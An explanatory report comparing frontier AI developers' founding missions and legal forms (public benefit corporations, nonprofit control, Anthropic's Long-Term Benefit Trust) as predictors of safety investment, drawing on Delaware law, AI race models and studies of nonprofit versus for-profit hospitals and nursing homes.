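# Do Founding Mission and Legal Form Predict How Much AI Developers Invest in Safety?

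## The developers, their founding purposes and their legal forms

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They were founded for different reasons and take different legal forms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) recounts that some of its staff left about five years ago to start Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They complained that OpenAI did not focus enough on safety, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups ‘Benefiting Humanity’*. Google and Meta are ordinary listed companies. One might expect a developer with a safety mission, or with a legal form that protects a public purpose, to put more staff, computing power and money into making its systems safe. Evidence is needed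 to tell whether it does, and whether any difference lasts once investors, customers and rivals push for faster growth.

A developer's founding mission and legal form can vary independently. The mission is the purpose the founders stated when they set up the company, and the relevant part here is concern about catastrophic risk from AI. Legal form is the type of entity and the body that controls it.

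Outsiders can seldom see what a developer spends on safety, so they judge by visible features such as its legal structure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, includes each company's legal structure in the material behind its AI Safety Index. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, lawyers and economists, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from loosening its nonprofit's control. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, describes that letter and disputes its premise, arguing from legal theory and start-up finance that there is "no reliable basis" for assuming that a start-up with such a structure serves the public interest better than one without. Developers themselves encourage the view that these structures serve the public interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026),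 the prospectus for its first public share sale, presents the company's legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Gizmodo, by contrast, described all such forms as a bet that trust would decide which AI products people choose.

### Four legal arrangements

A conventional corporation is a for-profit company whose charter contains no public purpose that directors must weigh against shareholders' interests. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), venture capital firms that invest in such start-ups usually buy preferred shares and take seats on the board, and they often hold most of the votes. Through the board they influence budgets, pay and the hiring and firing of senior managers. Proposals to spend heavily on safety therefore go to people who answer to investors.

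A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, where most American start-ups incorporate, has offered the form since 2013 and made it easier for listed companies to adopt in 2020, according to the Grunin Center for Law & Social Entrepreneurship's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025). In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how a PBC differs from an ordinary corporation. Musk's offer was so far above Twitter's value that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a PBC could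 have had to consider more than the price.

PBC status governs what directors consider, but not who appoints them. Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's board. OpenAI is the leading example. Since October 2025 its business has been a PBC, OpenAI Group, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns only about a quarter of the shares, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight but changed course after pressure from the two attorneys general, the Delaware Department of Justice (2025) reported. When OpenAI announced the change, Fortune (2025) noted that no other AI company had a PBC under a nonprofit's board.

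Anthropic pursued a similar end through a different structure, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic designed this power to grow over time, and according to the company's announcement, the trustees' appointees became a majority only when Vas Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, joined the board. The Future of Life Institute records "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement.

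A mission without legal backing is not binding. For example, Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but ABC News points out that the words had no legal force.

### Eleven developers compared

The table covers nine established developers and two younger start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, whose combinations of founding purpose and legal form are rare among the nine. For companies outside the United States, "conventional" means an ordinary for-profit company.

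| Developer | Founding year | Purpose stated at founding | Form at founding | Form now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | PBC | Listed PBC; Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a board majority |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole | Nonprofit | PBC under nonprofit control |
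| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | To "solve intelligence" | Conventional | Part of Google, a listed conventional corporation |
| Meta | 2004, as Facebook | A social network; AI research came later | Conventional | Listed conventional corporation |
| xAI | 2023 | Understanding the universe | Conventional; benefit corporation a month later | Part of SpaceX, a listed conventional corporation |
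| Mistral | 2023 | Efficient, openly released models | Conventional | Conventional |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Research toward human-level general AI | Conventional | Conventional |
| Z.ai | 2019, as Zhipu AI | Turning university research into products | Conventional | Conventional |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Cloud computing | Unit of a conventional company | Unit of a conventional company |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Building superintelligence safely | Conventional | Conventional when last reported, in 2024 |
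| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | Making AI accessible and useful to everyone | PBC | PBC |

Two of these entries changed in 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November after a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) that xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February and is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *S-1/A* (2026).

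Sorting the eleven by mission and form gives four groups:

- **Mission and form:** Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **Mission only:** Safe Superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it, and its website promises to shield safety from "short-term commercial pressures". Weiss took that as a possible hint of an unusual structure, but Business Day (2024) reported a regular for-profit one.
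- **Form only:** Thinking Machines Lab. It is a PBC according to Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab*, and the mission on the investor page Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines* concerns access to AI and its usefulness, with no mention of catastrophe.
- **Neither:** Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and, on a strict reading, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Several of these placements are open to dispute. OpenAI's 2015 announcement was more about benefit than danger. OpenAI belongs with the mission companies mainly because its founders chose a nonprofit as the best vehicle for "safe and broadly beneficial" general AI, in wording that the Future of Life Institute quotes. DeepMind's slogan contained nothing about risk, but its co-founder Shane Legg had written about the dangers of machine superintelligence in his doctoral thesis two years earlier. Counting founders' known beliefs as well as their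 stated purpose would move DeepMind to the mission-only group.

xAI is the hardest case. Musk had warned for years that AI might wipe out life on Earth, and Fan and Nguyen attribute xAI's structure, like Anthropic's, to concern about safety. The company's papers do not bear this out. The Future of Life Institute at first gave its registered purpose as "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". A later edition of the index quotes a vaguer charter clause about a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Neither text mentions risk from AI.

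xAI's legal form has also changed. A Nevada state record, SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), lists the company under the chapter of state law for ordinary corporations. According to the Future of Life Institute, it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart of the PBC, in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. Weiss, writing two years later, still cites it as a benefit corporation. xAI could therefore belong to any of the four groups, depending on whether Musk's warnings count as a founding mission and whether it is classified by its legal form before or after May 2024. If xAI turns out to invest little in safety, that would be evidence against the idea that mission predicts investment if the warnings count as a mission, and evidence for it if they don't.

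Apart from DeepMind, every company with some claim to a mission or a special legal form is either OpenAI or was founded by people who left it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, Sutskever and Musk were among OpenAI's founders, and Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines Lab, was OpenAI's chief technology officer. Comparing these companies with the rest therefore partly means comparing one professional circle with everyone else, and a handful of related cases cannot separate the effect of a charter from the habits of the people who wrote it.

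### How rare the special forms are

Few AI developers outside that group adopt these structures. The Information, a technology news outlet, found that four of the 96 American-incorporated start-ups in its database of generative AI companies were nonprofits or benefit corporations. The count most likely dates from between December 2023, when The Information revealed xAI's benefit status, and August 2025, when news broke that xAI had dropped it. If the count included xAI and came after May 2024, by which time the company had given up that status, the correct number was three.

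Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer, told The Information that founders who need money avoid the added complexity of an unusual legal structure, which creates friction for investors. Weiss concludes that only a few start-ups with exceptional bargaining power can adopt one. A company that can raise billions on its own terms can also afford a large safety team, so unusual structures may correlate with high safety investment only because well-funded companies are more likely to have both. ABC News notes that the PBCs already on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, so they offer little help in comparing spending.

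### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the staff, computing power and money that a developer devotes to making its AI systems safe. Staff are the easiest of these for outsiders to count. The staff share is the number of full-time safety staff divided by the total number of staff. It falls when a company hires salespeople, even if no safety researcher leaves, and it excludes engineers who spend only part of their time on safety.

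The compute share is the computing power used for safety work divided by a stated total. The total has to be stated because the same safety work is a much larger fraction of research computing than of all computing, which includes running models for customers. It is also hard to settle what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer can classify that work as either safety or product development.

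Spending would be the most natural measure of safety investment, but accounting rules do not require companies to report it separately, and the large sums developers announce often pay for something else. The Future of Life Institute reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience". Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to ABC News. Both commitments are evidence of a public purpose, but they count as safety investment only to the extent that the money goes into making the company's own systems safe.

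All three measures depend on what "safety" covers. Weiss distinguishes "AI safety", which usually refers to future catastrophic risks, from "AI ethics", which deals with present harms such as bias, loss of privacy and hate speech, but adds that not everyone accepts this distinction. Companies' own safety figures can include both, along with content moderation and computer security.

How developers rank on safety staffing can depend on which work counts as safety and whether staff are measured as a share or a total. In an invented example, a research laboratory has 2,000 employees, with 100 working on catastrophic risk and 60 on moderation and security. A larger company that also runs a social network has 20,000 employees, with 200 on catastrophic risk and 3,000 on moderation and security. If only catastrophic risk counts, safety staff make up 5% of the laboratory and 1% of the larger company,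 although the larger company has twice as many of them. If moderation and security also count, the shares are 8% and 16%, so the larger company ranks higher.

xAI came close to this in March 2025, when it bought the social platform X for $33 billion (Fortune, 2026). Under the broad definition, the deal immediately added X's moderators to xAI's safety staff, though nobody had started any new work on catastrophic risk. The narrow definition is the better test of a mission based on concern about catastrophe. It needs one exception, to count security staff who protect a model from theft, because a stolen model could do catastrophic harm.

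## What law and economics predict about safety spending

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute for such companies lets directors put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to spend a given amount on it, and any such legal requirement would probably be in that statute. Any prediction about spending therefore has to start from the directors' incentives.

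### The Delaware statute

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company that adopts this legal form to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Almost any good effect on people other than stockholders qualifies, whether artistic, medical or technological. Anthropic's 2021 charter, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, promised to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. That purpose is broad enough to cover both releasing a useful model and testing one for dangers.

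The directors' main duty is to balance this benefit against the interests of stockholders and others, and the statute sets no weights or order of priority. A board could meet this duty whether it spent 1% or 20% of its budget on safety.

Courts will seldom second-guess the balance directors strike. A decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not in itself a conflict, although it gives a director a reason to favor growth. Failing to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict or the charter sets a stricter rule, so the company can usually protect that director from paying damages. People whom an unsafe model might harm have no claim under these provisions, because the provisions give directors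 no duty to them.

This protection applies equally to generous and meager safety budgets. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, directors of ordinary corporations already enjoy similar deference when they consider other people's interests. Some scholars therefore regard the PBC form as nearly redundant. The form matters most in cases like the sale of Twitter, where an ordinary board could not easily have refused the offer.

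A PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of it. Because the board picks the standards, a developer could report the number of safety tests it ran and never disclose its safety budget. The developer doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside certifier unless its charter or bylaws require it.

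Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion company, which would make 2% worth $20 billion. Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, a few employees with valuable shareholdings could meet the $2 million threshold. They would still have to convince a court that no sensible person would have approved the board's decision.

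Delaware has made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation (PBC). Section 363 of *Public Benefit Corporations* (Delaware Code, 2017) set special voting rules for certain charter amendments and mergers, some of which needed a two-thirds vote (Association of American Law Schools, 2021, appendix). The section now covers only mergers involving nonprofits. General corporate law applies wherever the PBC provisions have no rule, so a company can drop its public benefit the same way it would amend any other part of its charter. The board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

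### Enforcement under nonprofit control and Anthropic's trust

A nonprofit has no stockholders. *Amoral Drift* explains that its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes, and that typically only they and the state attorney general can sue over a breach. An attorney general does not lose money when a company gives up profit, and can act without buying shares. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used this authority when OpenAI restructured. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, conclude that OpenAI tried in 2025 to curb the power of its nonprofit's directors and found it difficult because the two states regulate the nonprofit. Nonprofit control is therefore harder to abandon than PBC status, but like PBC status it sets no minimum for safety spending. An attorney general can object when a charity abandons its purpose, but would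 struggle to show that the law requires a safety team of 8% of staff rather than 4%.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depends on private enforcement. The company's legal advisers have described an agreement under which Anthropic itself, or a large enough group of long-standing stockholders, can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* points out that this enforcement is weak because stockholders have a reason to sue trustees who cost them money, but hardly any reason to sue trustees who let a profitable but unsafe plan go ahead. Stockholders can also use a failsafe provision to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who designed the trust explain, in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), that the supermajority required for this grows over time because commitment matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.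 Fried and Reiter call the provision a "kill switch" and argue that it limits the harm trustees can do to investors, but also makes the trustees more likely to do too little for the mission.

### Whether directors use their freedom

The main argument for special legal forms is that they free directors to turn down profit. *Amoral Drift*, by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, explains why directors might need that freedom. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, and a bidder who intends to adopt it offers shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike the practice sell. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and adopt the practice themselves. An AI developer's directors would face the same pressure to cut its safety budget if doing so would raise the share price. Directors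 of a public benefit corporation can lawfully refuse the bid, and if a nonprofit or trust appoints them, the bidder cannot simply replace them.

*Amoral Drift* argues that AI companies face more pressure from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, than from shareholders, whom the theory treats as the threat. An AI developer depends on scarce researchers and on computing power from large technology companies, and either group can withdraw. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which no shareholder could remove, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, a major investor and supplier. The law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded from this that a company serious about a social purpose must limit the power of executives as well as investors, according to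 Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

Fried and Reiter worry instead that protected directors may do too much. Their precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with the power to defend the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board's dismissal of Sam Altman failed and many of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left. If they are right, a legal form that strongly protects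 directors could reduce a developer's safety staff. But they have only two cases, and neither began as a dispute about a budget.

### Founders, staff and public promises

A founding mission could raise safety spending under any legal form, including a conventional corporation. Founders who fear a catastrophe tend to hire people who share that fear, and those people argue for safety work whenever the company allocates staff and computers.

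Growth weakens the selection of committed staff. Nolan reports a culture clash at Anthropic between "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists, whose movement has long worried about AI risk. The committed staff also have a reason to want growth, because they own shares.

A developer that sincerely cares about safety may still put most of any new money into capabilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes that its rivals are less careful and concludes that the safest course is to build advanced AI first. The paper attributes a version of this reasoning to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has argued that being at the frontier gives the company leverage over the industry's safety standards.

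A third argument is that a company could damage its reputation and lose staff and customers if it broke a promise about safety. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Amodei said at Anthropic's stock market debut that an "obsession with safety" had been part of the company from the start. Gadinis told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that a listing would help outsiders check whether the company keeps its promise, because more people will ask questions and the company will want investors' trust.

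A company's reputation suffers only if people can see that it broke a promise, though, and it is hard to see when a company has broken a mission statement that contains no number. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also finds similar statements across the leading companies, including Google DeepMind, which has no special legal form. Outsiders can infer little about a company's safety budget from a statement that any company can publish for free. They would learn more from a published minimum share of computing for safety, checked by an outside auditor, because that commitment would be expensive for a company that didn't mean it.

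### How competition could squeeze safety

Economists have modeled developers as racers who can gain speed by cutting safety. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues published an early version of this model in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team chooses a level of safety, and a higher level lowers its chance of winning. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to the level it chose. Every team has a reason to cut safety a little to get ahead, and its rivals have a reason to follow.

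Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work) but leaves less for safety. As more firms join the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources improve safety when there are few competitors but can worsen it when there are many. A developer's wealth can therefore affect its safety record independently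 of its mission.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts illustrative numbers on the pressure. In this model a company slows down only if an extra month of delay removes enough risk of catastrophe to clear a hurdle. For each of N racing companies the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. The first term is Nr because each company bears only one Nth of the risk that its own speed adds. The second term is the gain from taking customers away from rivals. With three companies, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slowed all three together, nobody would lose ground to a rival, and the hurdle would be only 0.25%.

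In the model, the critical period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. The three racing companies get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and fitted κ so that racing companies would put half their computing into capability research, so these figures are not forecasts. The comparison of the two terms is the useful result, because impatience and shared risk alone cannot explain a race that fast.

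In one of Gan's variations, which resembles a world where every developer has a mission, each company counts the full risk of its own research instead of a third of it. The hurdle drops to 2.75% a month, the share of computing used for capability research falls from 50% to 3.1%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%. One careful company among three achieves much less because its rivals slow down only partly. Depending on the size of the prize, they may not slow down at all in response to a small act of restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect a credible commitment by one firm to make the others more cautious. Fried and Reiter are pessimistic and predict that unguarded companies will take any profitable business a guarded one refuses.

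Gan's model also gives a reason for caution about spending figures, because it shows how a developer could have a large safety program and still be racing. Its main version fixes safety at 5% of computing. When Gan raises that share to 25% for every company, the companies put all their remaining computing into capability research and race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, still far above the level under a common rule. The model probably exaggerates this response, because companies in it earn nothing from serving customers.

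The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from a company that gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety. Giving more to safety means taking computing from customers, which worsens service now, or from capability research, which delays every new model. A company that needs revenue this year will resist worsening its service, and a company with a rival close behind will resist delaying its models.

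*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to the opponent's last move. Boards of directors may behave differently from volunteers in an experiment, but the result suggests looking for cuts in safety spending among developers that have fallen behind.

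Competition can lead firms to hold back instead of racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance, knowing that a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is moderate, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci add in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that firms sometimes wait too long to learn from a rival's experience with a new system before they advance.

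### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer chooses s, the percentage of its budget that goes to safety. The last percentage point is worth 6 − s to its profits and 18 − s to the public, in the same units. Each additional point is worth less than the one before, and the public gains more than the company does. The developer gives public benefit a weight w, between 0 and 1, and gives profit the remaining weight, 1 − w. It keeps adding to safety until the last point is worth nothing on this weighted scale:

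(1 − w)(6 − s) + w(18 − s) = 0, which gives s = 6 + 12w.

A developer that cares only about profit (w = 0) spends 6% on safety, and one with w = 0.25 spends 9%. Suppose competition makes safety less profitable, so that the last point of spending adds only 2 − s to profits. The developer then chooses s = 2 + 16w.

| Invented developer | Worth of the last point to profits | w | Safety spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
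| Profit only, no pressure | 6 − s | 0 | 6% |
| Some weight on the public, no pressure | 6 − s | 0.25 | 9% |
| Profit only, under pressure | 2 − s | 0 | 2% |
| Some weight on the public, under pressure | 2 − s | 0.25 | 6% |
| Profit only, customers pay for safety | 9 − s | 0 | 9% |

Under pressure, the developer with a mission spends 6% and a purely profit-seeking company spends 2%. Without pressure, they spend 9% and 6%. On these numbers, both companies cut back under pressure, but the gap between them grows from three points to four. Comparing the developer with a mission under pressure to the profit-seeking company without pressure would hide this difference, because both spend 6%.

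The gap narrows only if the weight w falls, as the theory of amoral drift predicts. At w = 0.1, the pressured developer spends 3.6%, which is 1.6 percentage points more than its profit-seeking rival. PBC status allows directors to choose a w above zero. Founders and staff largely determine its value, and a nonprofit or trust may stop investors from lowering it.

In the last row, a company with w = 0 still spends 9% because its customers are willing to pay for safety, so spending does not reveal motive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows how this could happen, using the example of competing travel agencies that rent a chatbot from an AI developer. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agencies' reputations suffer, so they will pay more for a safer model. The developer therefore gains from making the model safer, even if nobody blames the developer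 for mistakes. It may still invest too little, because it captures only part of what its customers gain. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

The kind of safety work a developer funds can help distinguish these motives. A developer trying to satisfy customers should focus on the failures they notice, such as wrong answers and offensive output, while one concerned about catastrophe should fund work that no customer asked for.

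### What the evidence can test

The arguments lead to different expectations, and each could turn out to be false:

- If founding mission matters, developers whose founders feared catastrophe should devote larger shares of staff and computing to catastrophic risk, whatever their legal form. Safe Superintelligence should resemble Anthropic more than it resembles Thinking Machines Lab. The difference should appear early and may shrink as founders leave and new staff arrive.
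- If legal form matters, spending should change after a developer changes its form while its leaders stay the same, or hold up better than at comparable companies when investors want cuts. Nonprofit control should have a stronger effect than PBC status alone, because an attorney general can enforce it and a majority of stockholders cannot vote it away. In quiet years the form may have no visible effect at all.
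- If commercial pressure matters, safety shares should fall at developers of every kind when rivals catch up or investors demand growth, and fall most at those that are behind. A steady or growing gap between mission-driven and conventional developers would mean that the mission had survived. A closing gap would point to drift.
- If customers are what matters, spending should follow the kind of customer a developer serves, with little relation to its mission or form, and should go mainly to the failures that those customers notice.

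## What studies of other industries found about ownership form and spending on quality

Health care offers a much larger sample than the few frontier AI developers. The United States has thousands of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and nursing homes that do similar work, are paid by the same public insurers, and report their staffing and costs. Nursing hours per resident are reasonably comparable to the share of an AI developer's staff who work on safety, because they account for much of the cost of quality and owners can cut them to raise profit.

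A difference between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes could come from either their legal form or their mission. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes nonprofit homes as the work of religious or community groups, so the legal form usually comes with a mission. Organizations that change form are more informative, because their location and history stay the same while who has a claim on their profits changes.

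### Nonprofit and for-profit care compared

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003, most of them American. Nonprofit homes, a group that often included government-run ones, had 11% more or better-qualified staff (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). Counting only hours, the difference was about 25 minutes of nursing per resident per day. Pressure ulcers (bedsores) were also less common in nonprofit homes (odds ratio 0.91). Nonprofits used physical restraints slightly less and did slightly better in inspections, but chance could explain both differences.

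Results varied widely around the average. All statistically significant differences favored nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three, while most of the other studies had mixed results. The staffing results varied far more than would be expected by chance, and none of the explanations Comondore and colleagues had chosen in advance, such as country or year, accounted for the variation. Nonprofit status alone therefore predicted little about any particular home.

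*Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types* gives more recent figures for 9,510 American nursing homes. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, pays some homes far more per day than others. At rates of $175 or less, for-profit homes provided 3.35 hours of nursing per resident per day and nonprofit homes provided 3.79. At rates above $300, the figures were 4.09 and 4.56. The gap was about as large among the worst-paid homes as among the best-paid. But the best-paid for-profit homes provided more nursing per resident than the worst-paid nonprofit ones, so revenue mattered at least as much as ownership. These are simple averages, and places with high rates may differ in other ways.

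Hospitals show a similar pattern. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals in ten states. At the for-profits, 71% of nurses said staffing was unsafe, against 54% at the nonprofits. The 30-day death rate among surgical patients was 0.48 percentage points higher at the for-profits, and staffing accounted statistically for 45% of that difference. The for-profits were in better financial shape, with an average operating margin of 6.9%, against -1.8% at the nonprofits. Older research is less consistent, and *For-Profit Hospitals Have Thrived Because of Generous Public Reimbursement Schemes* describes the reviews as either mixed or favorable to nonprofit and public hospitals.

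Some of these gaps may come from differences in patients or prices. In dialysis, *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* reports a 4% lower rate of hospital admission at nonprofit clinics after adjustment for age, race, sex and time on dialysis. The gap disappeared after further adjustment for region, how long the owner had held the clinic, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist beforehand. In Germany, Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, found lower quality at for-profit homes in five of six categories, but those homes also charged about 10% less, which may explain part of the difference.

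Differences between patients probably don't fully explain why nonprofit nursing homes do better than for-profit ones. Ronald and colleagues describe two American studies that used the distance from where a patient lived to the nearest nonprofit nursing home as a substitute for random assignment. Both found more hospital admissions among residents of for-profit homes. This method addresses how patients sort themselves between homes, but it does not show whether nonprofit homes do better because of their legal form or because of the people who choose to run them.

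### Organizations that changed form or owner

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, followed American hospitals from 1984 to 1995. One to two years after a hospital became for-profit, an elderly patient's chance of dying within a year of admission was 9 percentage points higher than it had been five or more years before the change. Staff numbers and wages fell. Deaths within 30 days, which outsiders can more easily trace to the hospital, rose less, and the rise was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

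The harm was mostly temporary. By the third year the excess had vanished in the main analysis, although it was still 5 points in a comparison by area. Picone and colleagues suggest that the new managers cut skilled staff, then eased the cuts after seeing the results. Hospitals that stopped being for-profit did not get worse, so the disruption of changing owners is unlikely to be the cause. The estimates are imprecise because the sample contained only about 20 admissions for each of the 133 hospitals that became for-profit.

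Later research did not find the same harm. Karen Joynt and colleagues compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 similar ones that did not. Profit margins improved, but mortality and the quality of care processes did not change, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that the share of poor or minority patients did not change either. Ashish Jha, the senior author, called the focus on profit status "a distraction" in Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

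Neither study fully solves the problem that hospitals often convert because they are in financial trouble. New capital might rescue a failing hospital and hide the effect of the profit motive, or an earlier decline might continue and be mistaken for an effect of conversion. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024), in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, therefore used changes in state law. Some states require a nonprofit hospital to get approval from the attorney general or another agency before it converts, which makes conversion less likely. If these rules affect hospitals only by changing whether they convert, researchers can use them to estimate the effect of conversion itself.

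A 2023 draft of the paper covers 5,064 hospitals, of which 509 became for-profit between 1991 and 2019. Conversion led hospitals to spend less on emergency rooms, provide less social work, and treat fewer patients on Medicaid, which pays hospitals less than private insurers do. The converted hospitals also did more profitable surgery, and emergency visits rose at nonprofit hospitals nearby. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size, since the central estimate is a cut of $55,000 in emergency spending per bed, while the average hospital spent about $40,000. According to the draft, the estimate reflects unusually troubled hospitals with large emergency rooms.

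The fall in Medicaid patients conflicts with Joynt's finding that the mix of patients stayed the same. But independent evidence supports the idea that owners' goals affect which services a hospital offers. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* examines more than 30 services at urban hospitals from 1988 to 2000. Nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals specialized according to how profitable the services were, and differences in goals explained this better than differences in access to capital.

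McHugh and colleagues suggest why existing hospitals differ so much when many conversions changed little. The gaps may reflect lasting differences in how organizations work and treat their staff, which a change of owner doesn't quickly alter. If the same holds for AI developers, founders and early staff would matter more than legal form, and a developer that changed its form might keep spending much as before, at least for a while. Changes in the quality of nursing homes are also hard to attribute to form alone. Ronald and colleagues found that homes that became for-profit declined on some measures, but homes that converted in the other direction generally started to improve before the change.

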